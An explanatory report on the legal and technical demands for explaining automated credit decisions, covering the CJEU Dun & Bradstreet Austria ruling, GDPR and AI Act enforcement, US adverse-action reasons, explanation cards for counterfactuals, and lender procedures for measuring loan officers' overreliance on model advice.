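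### An explanation that didn't fit the refusal

A mobile phone operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain. D&B had given CK little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally, and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019 the court found that D&B had infringed the GDPR. D&B still sent nothing more, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and CK sued again.

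The Vienna court that heard her new case noticed that her credit was very good according to D&B's information, although the operator had refused her for bad credit. D&B's explanation was vague and apparently also unfaithful, in that it did not describe the calculation behind the refusal.

A court-appointed expert wanted D&B to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted D&B to supply at least 25 comparable cases, not anonymised, according to Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He wrote it as advocate general, the adviser who proposes an answer before the judges rule. Supplying the cases would allow a good test, since anyone with the formula and the data could recompute the scores and see whether they match, but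 it would also show CK the finances of at least 25 strangers.

### What counts as an explanation

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't refuse to give one because its system is complicated. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. CK has to be able to understand which of her data D&B used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand how D&B used them.

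The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could write to its refused applicant: "We looked at the age of your oldest account, your late payments and how much of your credit limit you use. With one late payment instead of two, or credit use of 30% instead of 45%, we would have approved the loan." This would probably satisfy the Court, and it's far more useful to most people than the weights.

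The judgment's strictest requirement comes from the word "actually", which rules out an explanation that is merely plausible. A bank that passed on a language model's explanation of its own decision would need other evidence that those reasons produced the refusal. A counterfactual is easier to defend, even for an opaque model, because the bank can run the model on the changed data and check the decision.

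Richard de la Tour thought people should get enough information to verify for themselves that the stated method and criteria led to the result. The Court's answer doesn't include that test, so someone could receive a clear, short explanation without noticing that it is false. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, ask whether the ruling enhances transparency. The ruling makes explanations easier to understand but does less to help people check them.

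### Trade secrets go to a court or authority

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because the two sets of rights have to be weighed case by case and a country can't fix the outcome in advance.

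A company that claims secrecy must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person gets to see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the expert's 25 cases. An official who has the real formula can test the explanation against it, which CK couldn't do. But CK would still have to trust the official's conclusion, as the Vienna court had pointed out.

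Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, because people have no right to technical details that they couldn't understand. That is persuasive for a model with millions of parameters, but less so for a short interpretable one, because explaining it nearly amounts to giving its formula. If the invented lender tells an applicant that the score was 470 and would have been 510 with one fewer late payment, it has disclosed one of its three weights. The owner of a good, simple formula may therefore lose more by explaining it honestly than the owner of a black-box model would.

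### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit bureaus to warn that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough and that an explanation has to address the individual's own case. It also reminded the trade body that it can fine companies that don't comply. In another Austrian case, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit agency denied making automated decisions, but a court found that calculating a score counts as an automated decision when other companies rely substantially on it.

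In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found that the credit bureau KSV1870 had breached the GDPR by scoring a man automatically and failing to explain the score. An energy supplier had used the score to automatically refuse him a contract. noyb (2025), the campaign group that brought the complaint, reports that the authority banned KSV1870 from scoring him again without his consent and also reprimanded the supplier. A deployer that buys a score therefore can't rely on the seller alone to explain it. The decision wasn't final, and noyb expected appeals.

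German authorities and courts took a similar approach. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 over automated credit card refusals, as Clyde & Co discuss in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025). PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a court in Wiesbaden held in November that the credit bureau SCHUFA had to explain which factors, with what weights, produced one consumer's score of 85.96%.

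Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), then narrowed who can ask for an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a lower court ordered an explanation because such a score could lead to a refusal. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that order because nobody had established that anyone actually made a decision about him that relied heavily on the score. PPC Land reports in *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) that the court also held that day that the general economic statistics in a score aren't personal data. It left open whether a bureau must disclose them when it explains its scoring logic.

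Under the June decision, people may have to show that a company relied on a score before they can learn how the score works. That is harder for the energy supplier's customer, who wasn't told about the automated check, than for CK, who knew why the operator had refused her. German courts disagree about how much proof to demand. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* contrasts a Leipzig court, which accepted an abstract risk that the score was decisive, with appeal courts in Nuremberg and Munich, which wanted specific evidence.

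Having an employee approve every refusal may not free a bank from the duty to explain. The GDPR right covers only decisions made by a machine alone, but in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If loan officers almost never depart from the score, the bank's records of how often they accept it could be evidence that the bank draws strongly on it.

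### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that detect financial fraud.

| Article | Who | Main duty | Date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions on accuracy, limitations and how to interpret outputs | 2 December 2027 |
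| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint trained overseers with authority, monitor the system, keep logs, inform the people affected | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 (disputable) |

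Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to automatically rely on a machine's output. Under Article 13, the instructions should cover performance for specific groups of people where appropriate.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect six days before that date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scores, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

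It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* describes a delay to the duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stresses that the Act's general starting date hasn't moved. A borrower could therefore argue that the right already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them is in the postponed chapter. A lender could also cite the grace period in Article 111, which exempts systems already on the market before the high-risk duties begin unless their design later changes significantly. The lender probably has the better argument, so someone refused a loan in 2026 should rely on the GDPR.

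The grace period could also give lenders a reason to buy a scoring system before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

Once it applies, the right to an explanation in Article 86 will fill a gap, because it covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output as well as fully automated ones. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient whose doctor followed a biased diagnostic device couldn't use it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proposes a standard form of disclosure that could help deployers comply.

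### The American list of reasons

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. They can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Unlike the GDPR right, the applicant's right to reasons applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

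The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lets lenders choose reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The average can come from people who only just passed or from all applicants, and the choice matters. Suppose the invented lender has these figures:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average near the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
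|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | +40 | +30 | +50 |
| Late payments | −80 | −40 | −20 |
| Credit use | −90 | −90 | −50 |
| Total, with the starting 600 | 470 | 500 | 580 |

The applicant falls short only on late payments when compared with people near the cut-off, but also on credit use (by 40 points) and account age (by 10) when compared with everyone. Both lists are accurate, so a lender that would rather not discuss credit use can choose the first comparison without saying anything false.

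In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position in a circular that lenders can't use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders have to be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is close to Rudin's argument. A circular is only guidance, though, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 under new leadership. Lenders still have to give specific reasons whatever the circular's standing, because the Act and Regulation B require them.

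### How far the rules reach the three risks

These laws do the least to prevent misplaced trust. A loan officer who knows about automation bias still may not know which recommendation to doubt, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a limit on overreliance or specifically requires anyone to measure it. The duty in Article 13 to report performance for particular groups could help more. It might, for example, have warned the Michigan clinicians about older patients. However, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn that companies that build recruitment systems on another developer's language model may not get the technical information they need. The employers that deploy those systems may then struggle to oversee them.

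The European rules are stronger against misuse of explanations. The bank that uses gender but shows applicants only counterfactuals about income and job tenure tells them nothing false. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, though, its explanation is unlawful if applicants can't tell that the bank used their gender. Applicants couldn't notice the omission themselves, but a data protection authority can demand the model and find it. How well this works depends on how often and how quickly authorities investigate. CK won her case in October 2019 and was still trying to get an explanation when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

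The judgment doesn't address gaming, and the form of explanation it recommends is the most useful one to someone trying to game the score, because it gives a threshold to aim for, such as credit use of 30%. A lender that considers such a threshold a trade secret can submit it to the authority and ask to give a less exact answer, but it can't make that decision itself or give a misleading reason to protect its score. The AI Act exempts fraud detection systems, where gaming does the most obvious damage, from its high-risk duties, but any GDPR duties still apply.

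An American notice reveals less, because the lender can write "too many late payments" without saying how many would have been acceptable. This makes the rule harder to game, but someone who missed the cut-off by one late payment gets the same notice as someone who missed it by five.

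## Explanation cards for a refused loan

A counterfactual explanation for a refused loan might be that a higher bank balance would have secured it. This holds only for one exact set of data, which the applicant will probably never match, because saving the money may take years and other things in their life will change meanwhile. In a June 2026 proposal, revised in October, Günther and colleagues suggested attaching an explanation card to each explanation. The card is a short text that sets out which conclusions the reader can and can't safely draw.

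### From $4,000 to $14,000

In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. If f(x) is the model's score and t is the cut-off, the bank has told her only that f(x₀) < t and f(x_C) ≥ t, where x₀ is her current data and the counterfactual x_C is the same data with a $14,000 balance. Her plan therefore depends on assumptions about the rest of the model.

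She assumes that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. This is monotonicity, which in its simplest form means that

f(x_C + λe_j) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0

where e_j is one unit of input j, here the balance. A complex model could approve balances from $13,000 to $20,000 and refuse larger ones, perhaps because the few customers with more money in the training data happened to default.

She also assumes that being two years older and earning $5,000 more won't matter. Günther and colleagues call this stability of the counterfactual. It requires lower and upper limits l and u on each input, with x_C between them, such that

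f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u

A model with a separate rule for people aged 33 to 35 could make this assumption false. She would then save the whole $10,000 and still be refused because of her age.

Finally, she may assume that the same advice works for people like her. Stability around the input requires limits around x₀ such that

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) whenever l < x < u

The condition is that the model now refuses everyone within the limits and would approve them all after the same change. It fails if someone with $4,500 adds $10,000 but the model also refuses people in a small range that includes $14,500.

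Günther and colleagues illustrate all three failures with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on census data. Even a stable counterfactual may be useless, because limits as close as 31.9 and 32.1 years would satisfy the definition. A card therefore has to give the limits.

### A card for 100 DM of savings

Their loan card explains a decision tree trained on German credit records from the days of the Deutschmark. The tree has refused an applicant with no savings, and the card advises opening a savings account and putting 100 DM in it. It adds that:

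- the advice holds as long as savings are above 100 DM and the applicant doesn't open a checking account;
- housing and other loans make no difference;
- a change in something else, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal;
- applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM saved get the same refusal and the same advice.

The condition about the checking account is the most valuable part, because someone opening a savings account could easily open a checking account on the same visit. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warned of this problem in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. In their example, an applicant hears that she should raise her income and lower her debt. She changes jobs to do so, but is still refused the loan because the lender also counts length of employment.

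A decision tree makes these limits easy to find. It applies a series of tests, such as whether savings exceed 100 DM, and each route through the tests ends in a leaf with a decision. The results along a route define a box of permitted values, and the box for the approved leaf gives the stability of the counterfactual. Suppose that, in the dollar example, this box covers balances from $13,000 to $20,000. Adding the recommended $10,000 brings an applicant into that range if they start with $3,000 to $10,000. If the applicant's refused leaf covers balances up to $5,000, the advice works for everyone with $3,000 to $5,000 whose other data also fit. Someone with $2,000 would reach only $12,000, which is below the approved range.

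The card still has gaps. Its first sentence advises raising savings "to 100 DM", but the card guarantees approval only above 100 DM, so an applicant who saves exactly that amount may be refused. The card mentions age only when describing similar applicants. A 26-year-old who needs a year to save can't tell whether turning 27 would matter, although the proposal's opening example is about this kind of change.

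### A card for a doctor

The second card is for a doctor using SHAP to understand a model's prediction of heart disease for a patient. If the SHAP scores for age rise with patients' age, the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at an older age. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, the scores rose with age, but raising the patient's age lowered the prediction. A plot of the scores for age alone leaves out the scores for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which can also change with age.

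The card plots the scores of the 50 most similar patients and adds two lines showing the most and the least that the prediction moves when only age changes. The doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but should disregard it if they are far apart. The lines come from patients in the data, so they don't guarantee anything about a new patient who falls within the same ranges.

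### What an explanation can rule out

Without a card, an explanation may give no reliable information about how a complex model treats anyone else. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they revised in November 2026. Imagine that the refused applicant lists every model the bank might be using. The refusal rules out all those that would have approved her. Call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation may rule out more, leaving F_explain. It is informative if, for a random sample S of people,

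Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

where |S means that only the predictions for those people count. In other words, there has to be some chance that the explanation excludes a pattern of predictions that was possible before.

If the bank might be using a decision tree of any depth, an ordinary counterfactual doesn't rule out any set of decisions about other people. For any such set, some tree makes those decisions and also approves the $14,000 version of the applicant, by giving that one point a tiny leaf of its own. A hundred counterfactuals don't help, because the tree can have a hundred extra leaves. Similar proofs apply to SHAP on deep trees and gradients on smooth functions.

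If the tree's depth is limited, the explanation does rule out some combinations of scores for other people. A tree with at most two questions in a row has at most four leaves, each giving one score. The refused applicant takes up one leaf and the counterfactual another, so at most two remain. Three more people therefore can't each have a separate score of their own.

A limit on how fast the score can change also works. Suppose the counterfactual scores 0.60, the cut-off is 0.50, and the score can fall by at most 0.01 for each $100 change in the balance. The balance can then drift by $1,000 in either direction without causing a refusal, if nothing else changes.

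For a complex model, a counterfactual is still informative if it is provably the nearest point that the model would approve, because the model must then refuse every closer point. But this tells the applicant which changes would be too small, when she wants to know how much margin she would have once she qualifies. Practical software usually searches for a close point without proving that it is the closest.

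The result is about what can be concluded with certainty. A counterfactual still makes some models less plausible, because a model trained on real borrowers is unlikely to build a tiny leaf around one hypothetical person. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions based on probability to future work. They accept that explanations can be useful for finding bugs without any guarantee, but a borrower about to spend two years saving has more reason to want one. Being informative is also a low standard, because an informative explanation can still be of no practical help.

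Simple models make cards easier to write because the limits a card should state follow from the model's formula. With one fewer late payment, the invented lender's applicant would have 10 points to spare, enough to cover another five percentage points of credit use. The lender could therefore use the card to promise approval with one late payment and credit use of up to 50%, and add that an older account can only help. The lender's other advice is to cut credit use to 30%, but an applicant who got it down only to 31% would still fail. Advising 25% would leave some room for error.

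An interpretable model isn't necessarily simple, though. SHAP scores can be uninformative even for a model that adds up one curve per input, if nothing limits how much the curves can jump. Deployers of such a model should show people the curve instead of a single SHAP score.

### Certifying an interpretation of a language model

No comparable card exists for the inside of a language model. Researchers often interpret a model by training a simpler network to imitate part of it, then labelling the features that become active in the imitation. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how far people can trust these labels in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in September. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence about culturing a pathogen switched the active features to ones about workplace culture. In the least stable layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, roughly 8 or 9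 of the 20 most active features remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 2 remained after the sentence was rewritten.

Ladner and Althoff then used verification software to certify how closely an imitation follows the original. For a layer that the original computes as M and the imitation as T, they look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

|M(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ

for every component of the output and every internal state h in a region around the sentence. As on a loan card, the guarantee covers a whole region rather than one point. Retraining one GPT-2 imitation with this test in mind reduced the certified gap by about 90%.

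Even so, they could prove that only 2 or 3 of its top 20 features would survive rewording. Part of the trouble is that GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym edits, so a faithful interpretation of it will also be unstable. The certificates cover one layer at a time, and the regions are still too small to link into a proof for the whole model. A bank that uses a language model to decide on loans therefore can't yet offer a certified account of the model's internal reasons.

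### Who computes the guarantee

Günther and colleagues want to shift responsibility from the person reading an explanation to the organisation supplying it. A bank can compute the limits and fill in a text template automatically if it built its own decision tree, but if it bought an opaque model, it needs the provider to do this. Any right the applicant has to an explanation is usually against the bank.

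Testing the model from outside is a weaker substitute. If the bank tries 1,000 random points within the proposed limits and the model approves them all, the bank can be 95% confident that the model refuses less than about 0.3% of that region. It still can't promise that a particular applicant won't fall in a part the model refuses. Software that inspects the model itself can do better. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called FACET, which efficiently finds guaranteed ranges for random forests. The paper notes that two other methods give ranges without a guarantee, and that a third is too slow for reasonably sized forests unless run without its guarantee.

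A card is easier to hold a bank to than a vague list of reasons, because a single refusal within the stated limits proves the card wrong. That might lead a cautious bank to write limits so narrow that few applicants could use them. The bank also has another reason to avoid wide limits, since each card reveals part of the model to competitors and to applicants who want to game it.

### Do applicants understand the cards?

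Nobody has tested these cards on applicants, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The closest evidence comes from VanNostrand and colleagues, who showed 252 American adults refused loan applications. About half saw single values that would have led to approval, such as an income of $854, and the others saw ranges guaranteed to lead to approval, such as $412 to $1,013. Participants then answered 12 questions about which changes would work, whether a new application would succeed, and which input was closest to causing a refusal.

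People given ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for people given single values. Some of this advantage comes from the test's design, because the questions were about points that the single values didn't cover. But real applicants also have to judge such points. Of the 125 people given single values, 45 described judging applications by how close they were to the suggested one. This assumes that closer applications are more likely to be approved, which may not hold for a complex model.

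Ranges didn't make the advice seem sensible. Across both groups, 69 people were confused about why the advice called for particular values, for example when it was to ask for a larger loan. The 100 DM card could confuse people too, because it doesn't explain why opening a checking account would spoil an application. The card is also all text. In the experiment, people understood charts and text about equally well but took 6.0 minutes with charts and 8.2 with text, so a bank could reasonably show the limits in a chart instead.

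Applicants may understand a card well and still be steered to the wrong route. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested this in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. In their first experiment, 100 people advised students who had been turned down for internships on which courses to take before reapplying. Their plans succeeded in 78.5% of cases with a counterfactual and 77.2% with a ranked list of the most important skills, which is similar to an American lender's list of reasons. When the timetable made the counterfactual's courses slow to complete, successful plans took 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the list. Participants still preferred the counterfactual by 74% to 26%.

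The software that produced the advice didn't know the timetable, just as a bank doesn't know whether an applicant is about to have a child. In a later experiment, showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate, but when the timetable interfered, the plans were still slower than those made with the list. A card could offer two routes to approval, each with its own limits, and name the other inputs that matter so that applicants can look for a third.

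### When the model changes before the applicant returns

The guarantee on a card covers the model that refused the applicant, and the proposal doesn't discuss what happens when the bank replaces that model. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain credit models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. An applicant could save 100 DM, meet every condition on the card, and find that the new model requires 150 DM.

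Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. According to Barocas and colleagues, they argued that the law should treat the advice as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed since. With an ordinary counterfactual, a promise read literally would almost never bind the bank, because it requires every other detail to stay the same and the 32-year-old applicant will get older. A card makes the promise workable by specifying which other details may change.

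Honouring the cards after the model changes would cost the bank money. Suppose 200 applicants follow their cards and return, and the new model would refuse 40 of them. If a quarter of those 40 default and each default costs $2,000, honouring the cards costs $20,000, less the interest the other 30 pay. A bank could limit this cost by printing an expiry date on each card, as long as it leaves applicants enough time to follow the advice. The card should also state the interest rate, since an applicant who saves for two years to qualify for an affordable loan gains little from being approved for an expensive one.

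## A lender's safeguards, from purchase to withdrawal

The invented lender's three-weight score is easy to explain, but it ignores much of what loan officers know about applicants. Suppose a provider offers the lender a model that adds up points for ten inputs. Eight are figures from the application, and the other two are concepts, "stable income" and "recent financial shock", which a language model reads from the applicant's bank statements. Twenty loan officers will see the model's recommendation and make the final decision on about 200 applications a day.

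### Choosing the model

Rudin wanted anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones were. The lender can likewise measure how much accuracy it gives up by choosing the interpretable model. It runs the ten-input model and an opaque one on 2,000 recent loans with known outcomes. The two disagree on 100 loans, and the opaque model is right on 55 of them, which puts it ahead by 10 loans, or half a percentage point. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time, so the lender has little reason to prefer the opaque one.

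The lender should also test a version without the two concepts. If removing them barely reduced accuracy, the lender should buy that simpler version, which has no hidden step. Here the concepts add two points of accuracy, so the lender keeps them. All these comparisons leave out the applicants the lender refused.

The contract matters as much as the model's accuracy. The lender needs the full weights, permission to test the model, notice before any update, and a copy of every version it uses. If the provider can change the model without notice, the lender's test results may not apply to the version it is using.

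### Testing the explanations

The lender can easily check the sum by recalculating 1,000 scores from the published weights, all of which should match. Checking the concepts is harder, because "stable income" could depend on something other than income. Two experienced officers label 300 bank statements without seeing the model's labels, and the lender compares their labels with the model's, separately for salaried and self-employed applicants. It then edits some statements so that the same total pay arrives regularly instead of irregularly, which should raise the points for stable income. Changing a donation from one religious charity to another should have no effect.

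The explanations should also stay the same when the text contains ordinary typing errors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested this for models that sort text into categories. They removed one word at a time and treated the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence as the main reason for its answer. They then added typos, deleted or shuffled words, or translated the text into German and back. The main reason changed in 47% of cases for two older models and 12.5% for four newer, larger ones. For the older models, it changed about as often when the answer stayed the same.

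These were post-hoc explanations of film reviews and news stories, so the percentages may not apply to bank statements. The lender can still use the same method to count how often a typo changes the main reason for a refusal. A system could pass this test without giving faithful reasons. For example, if it gave "late payments" as the reason for every refusal, a typo would never change the reason, but the reason would often be wrong.

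### Deciding who sees what

Orgad and colleagues would judge an explanation by whether it changes someone's decision. The lender can apply this test to everything it plans to display. Applicants get an explanation card, officers get the points and a list of the model's known weaknesses, and the risk team gets the weights. Managers see approval and error rates for each group of applicants. Because the cards help people game the score, the lender also asks the provider for strategy-robust weights.

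An officer who spots an error must feel free to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the system and that they face no career penalty if they do, for example for processing fewer cases. Paying officers by the number of applications they finish gives them a financial reason to agree with the model, because overriding it takes longer.

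### The officer's screen

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether interrupting people makes them examine advice more carefully. Their 199 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave figures for each replacement it suggested.

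Two designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, one of them with a note when the AI was uncertain. Three others used cognitive forcing, an interruption meant to make people think. People either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. There was also a design without AI, and each participant tried two designs. These are the results for the questions on which the AI was wrong:

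| Result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Also picked the best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing helped, but people still did much worse than without AI. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the ingredient and its replacement together, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

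Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy either. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people with forcing did about 5 points worse when the AI was right (67% against 72%). A lender should therefore expect forcing to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, which is worthwhile only if following bad advice costs more than rejecting good advice.

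Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking gained most from forcing, but only in the harder task of getting the whole answer right. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% among other people could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient.

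Later experiments give mixed support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and took no extra mental effort. They found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but these questions reduced overreliance less. Combining the two kinds of question may not have helped, or may even have done harm. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Those judgements resemble lending decisions more closely than the meal task does, because they concern what a person will do.

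After an officer makes a decision, the lender's screen should list the points without arguing against that decision. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, a 2024 study, some people decided first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They overrelied on the AI about as much as people who got an ordinary explanation.

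*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that even a neutral explanation can increase reliance on the AI, compared with showing the prediction alone. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that novices in a loan-approval experiment relied more on the AI when it displayed high confidence. The lender should not display the model's confidence unless its own records show that the figure tracks accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a screen listing an AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Officers' opinions of a new screen are therefore a poor way to judge it.

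The lender has the officer record a decision and its main reason before seeing the recommendation, the points and, if the application is unusual, a warning. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three forcing designs, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting. But deciding first leaves a record of the officer's judgement before seeing the model's advice. The officer then gives a reason for the final decision, whether or not it matches the recommendation. If only disagreement required a reason, agreeing would be the quickest way to finish. At three extra minutes per application, the procedure adds ten hours of work a day.

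### Planting errors

The lender can test whether officers catch mistakes by secretly adding errors to the AI's advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this method, which is similar to companies sending their staff fake scam emails.

The lender first has to decide what counts as an error. A default doesn't prove that an approval was wrong, since even good borrowers sometimes default. It is better to plant mistakes that an officer can find in the file, such as a late payment counted twice or a one-off bonus treated as regular salary. Two senior colleagues should independently confirm each mistake. The test measures only how well officers catch these kinds of errors.

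Suppose the 20 officers see five planted errors each and accept 60 of the 100. Overreliance is 60%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096

or about 10 percentage points either way. This is a plausible result even for experienced staff. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors gave wrong answers 66% of the time when an AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for laypeople. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a simulated AI's suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

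Some officers would have made the same mistakes without the model. The lender can give the planted cases, without any advice, to officers who haven't seen them. If 35% of those officers make the same mistake, the advice accounts for only 25 of the 60 points.

Now suppose the lender wants to know whether a new screen reduces overreliance to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

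n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170

planted errors for each screen, or 340 in total. At one planted error per 100 real applications, this takes 170 working days. At one per 1,000, the rate in a medical example by Hunter and colleagues, it would take almost seven years.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but a careless officer will probably accept several errors. If the correlation between one officer's answers is 0.1, comparing ten officers on the old screen with ten on the new one can't reach 80% power, however many errors the lender plants. Every officer should therefore use both screens, in random order.

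Correct recommendations belong in the test as well, because an officer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure of how well people tell errors from correct work:

sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct recommendations rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The lender might get these results:

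| Screen | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| New | 55% | 20% | 0.97 |

Overreliance has fallen from 60% to 45%, as the lender hoped, but officers are no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones; they reject more of both. If the model is right 95% of the time, in every 1,000 applications they catch about 8 more errors and reject 95 more correct recommendations.

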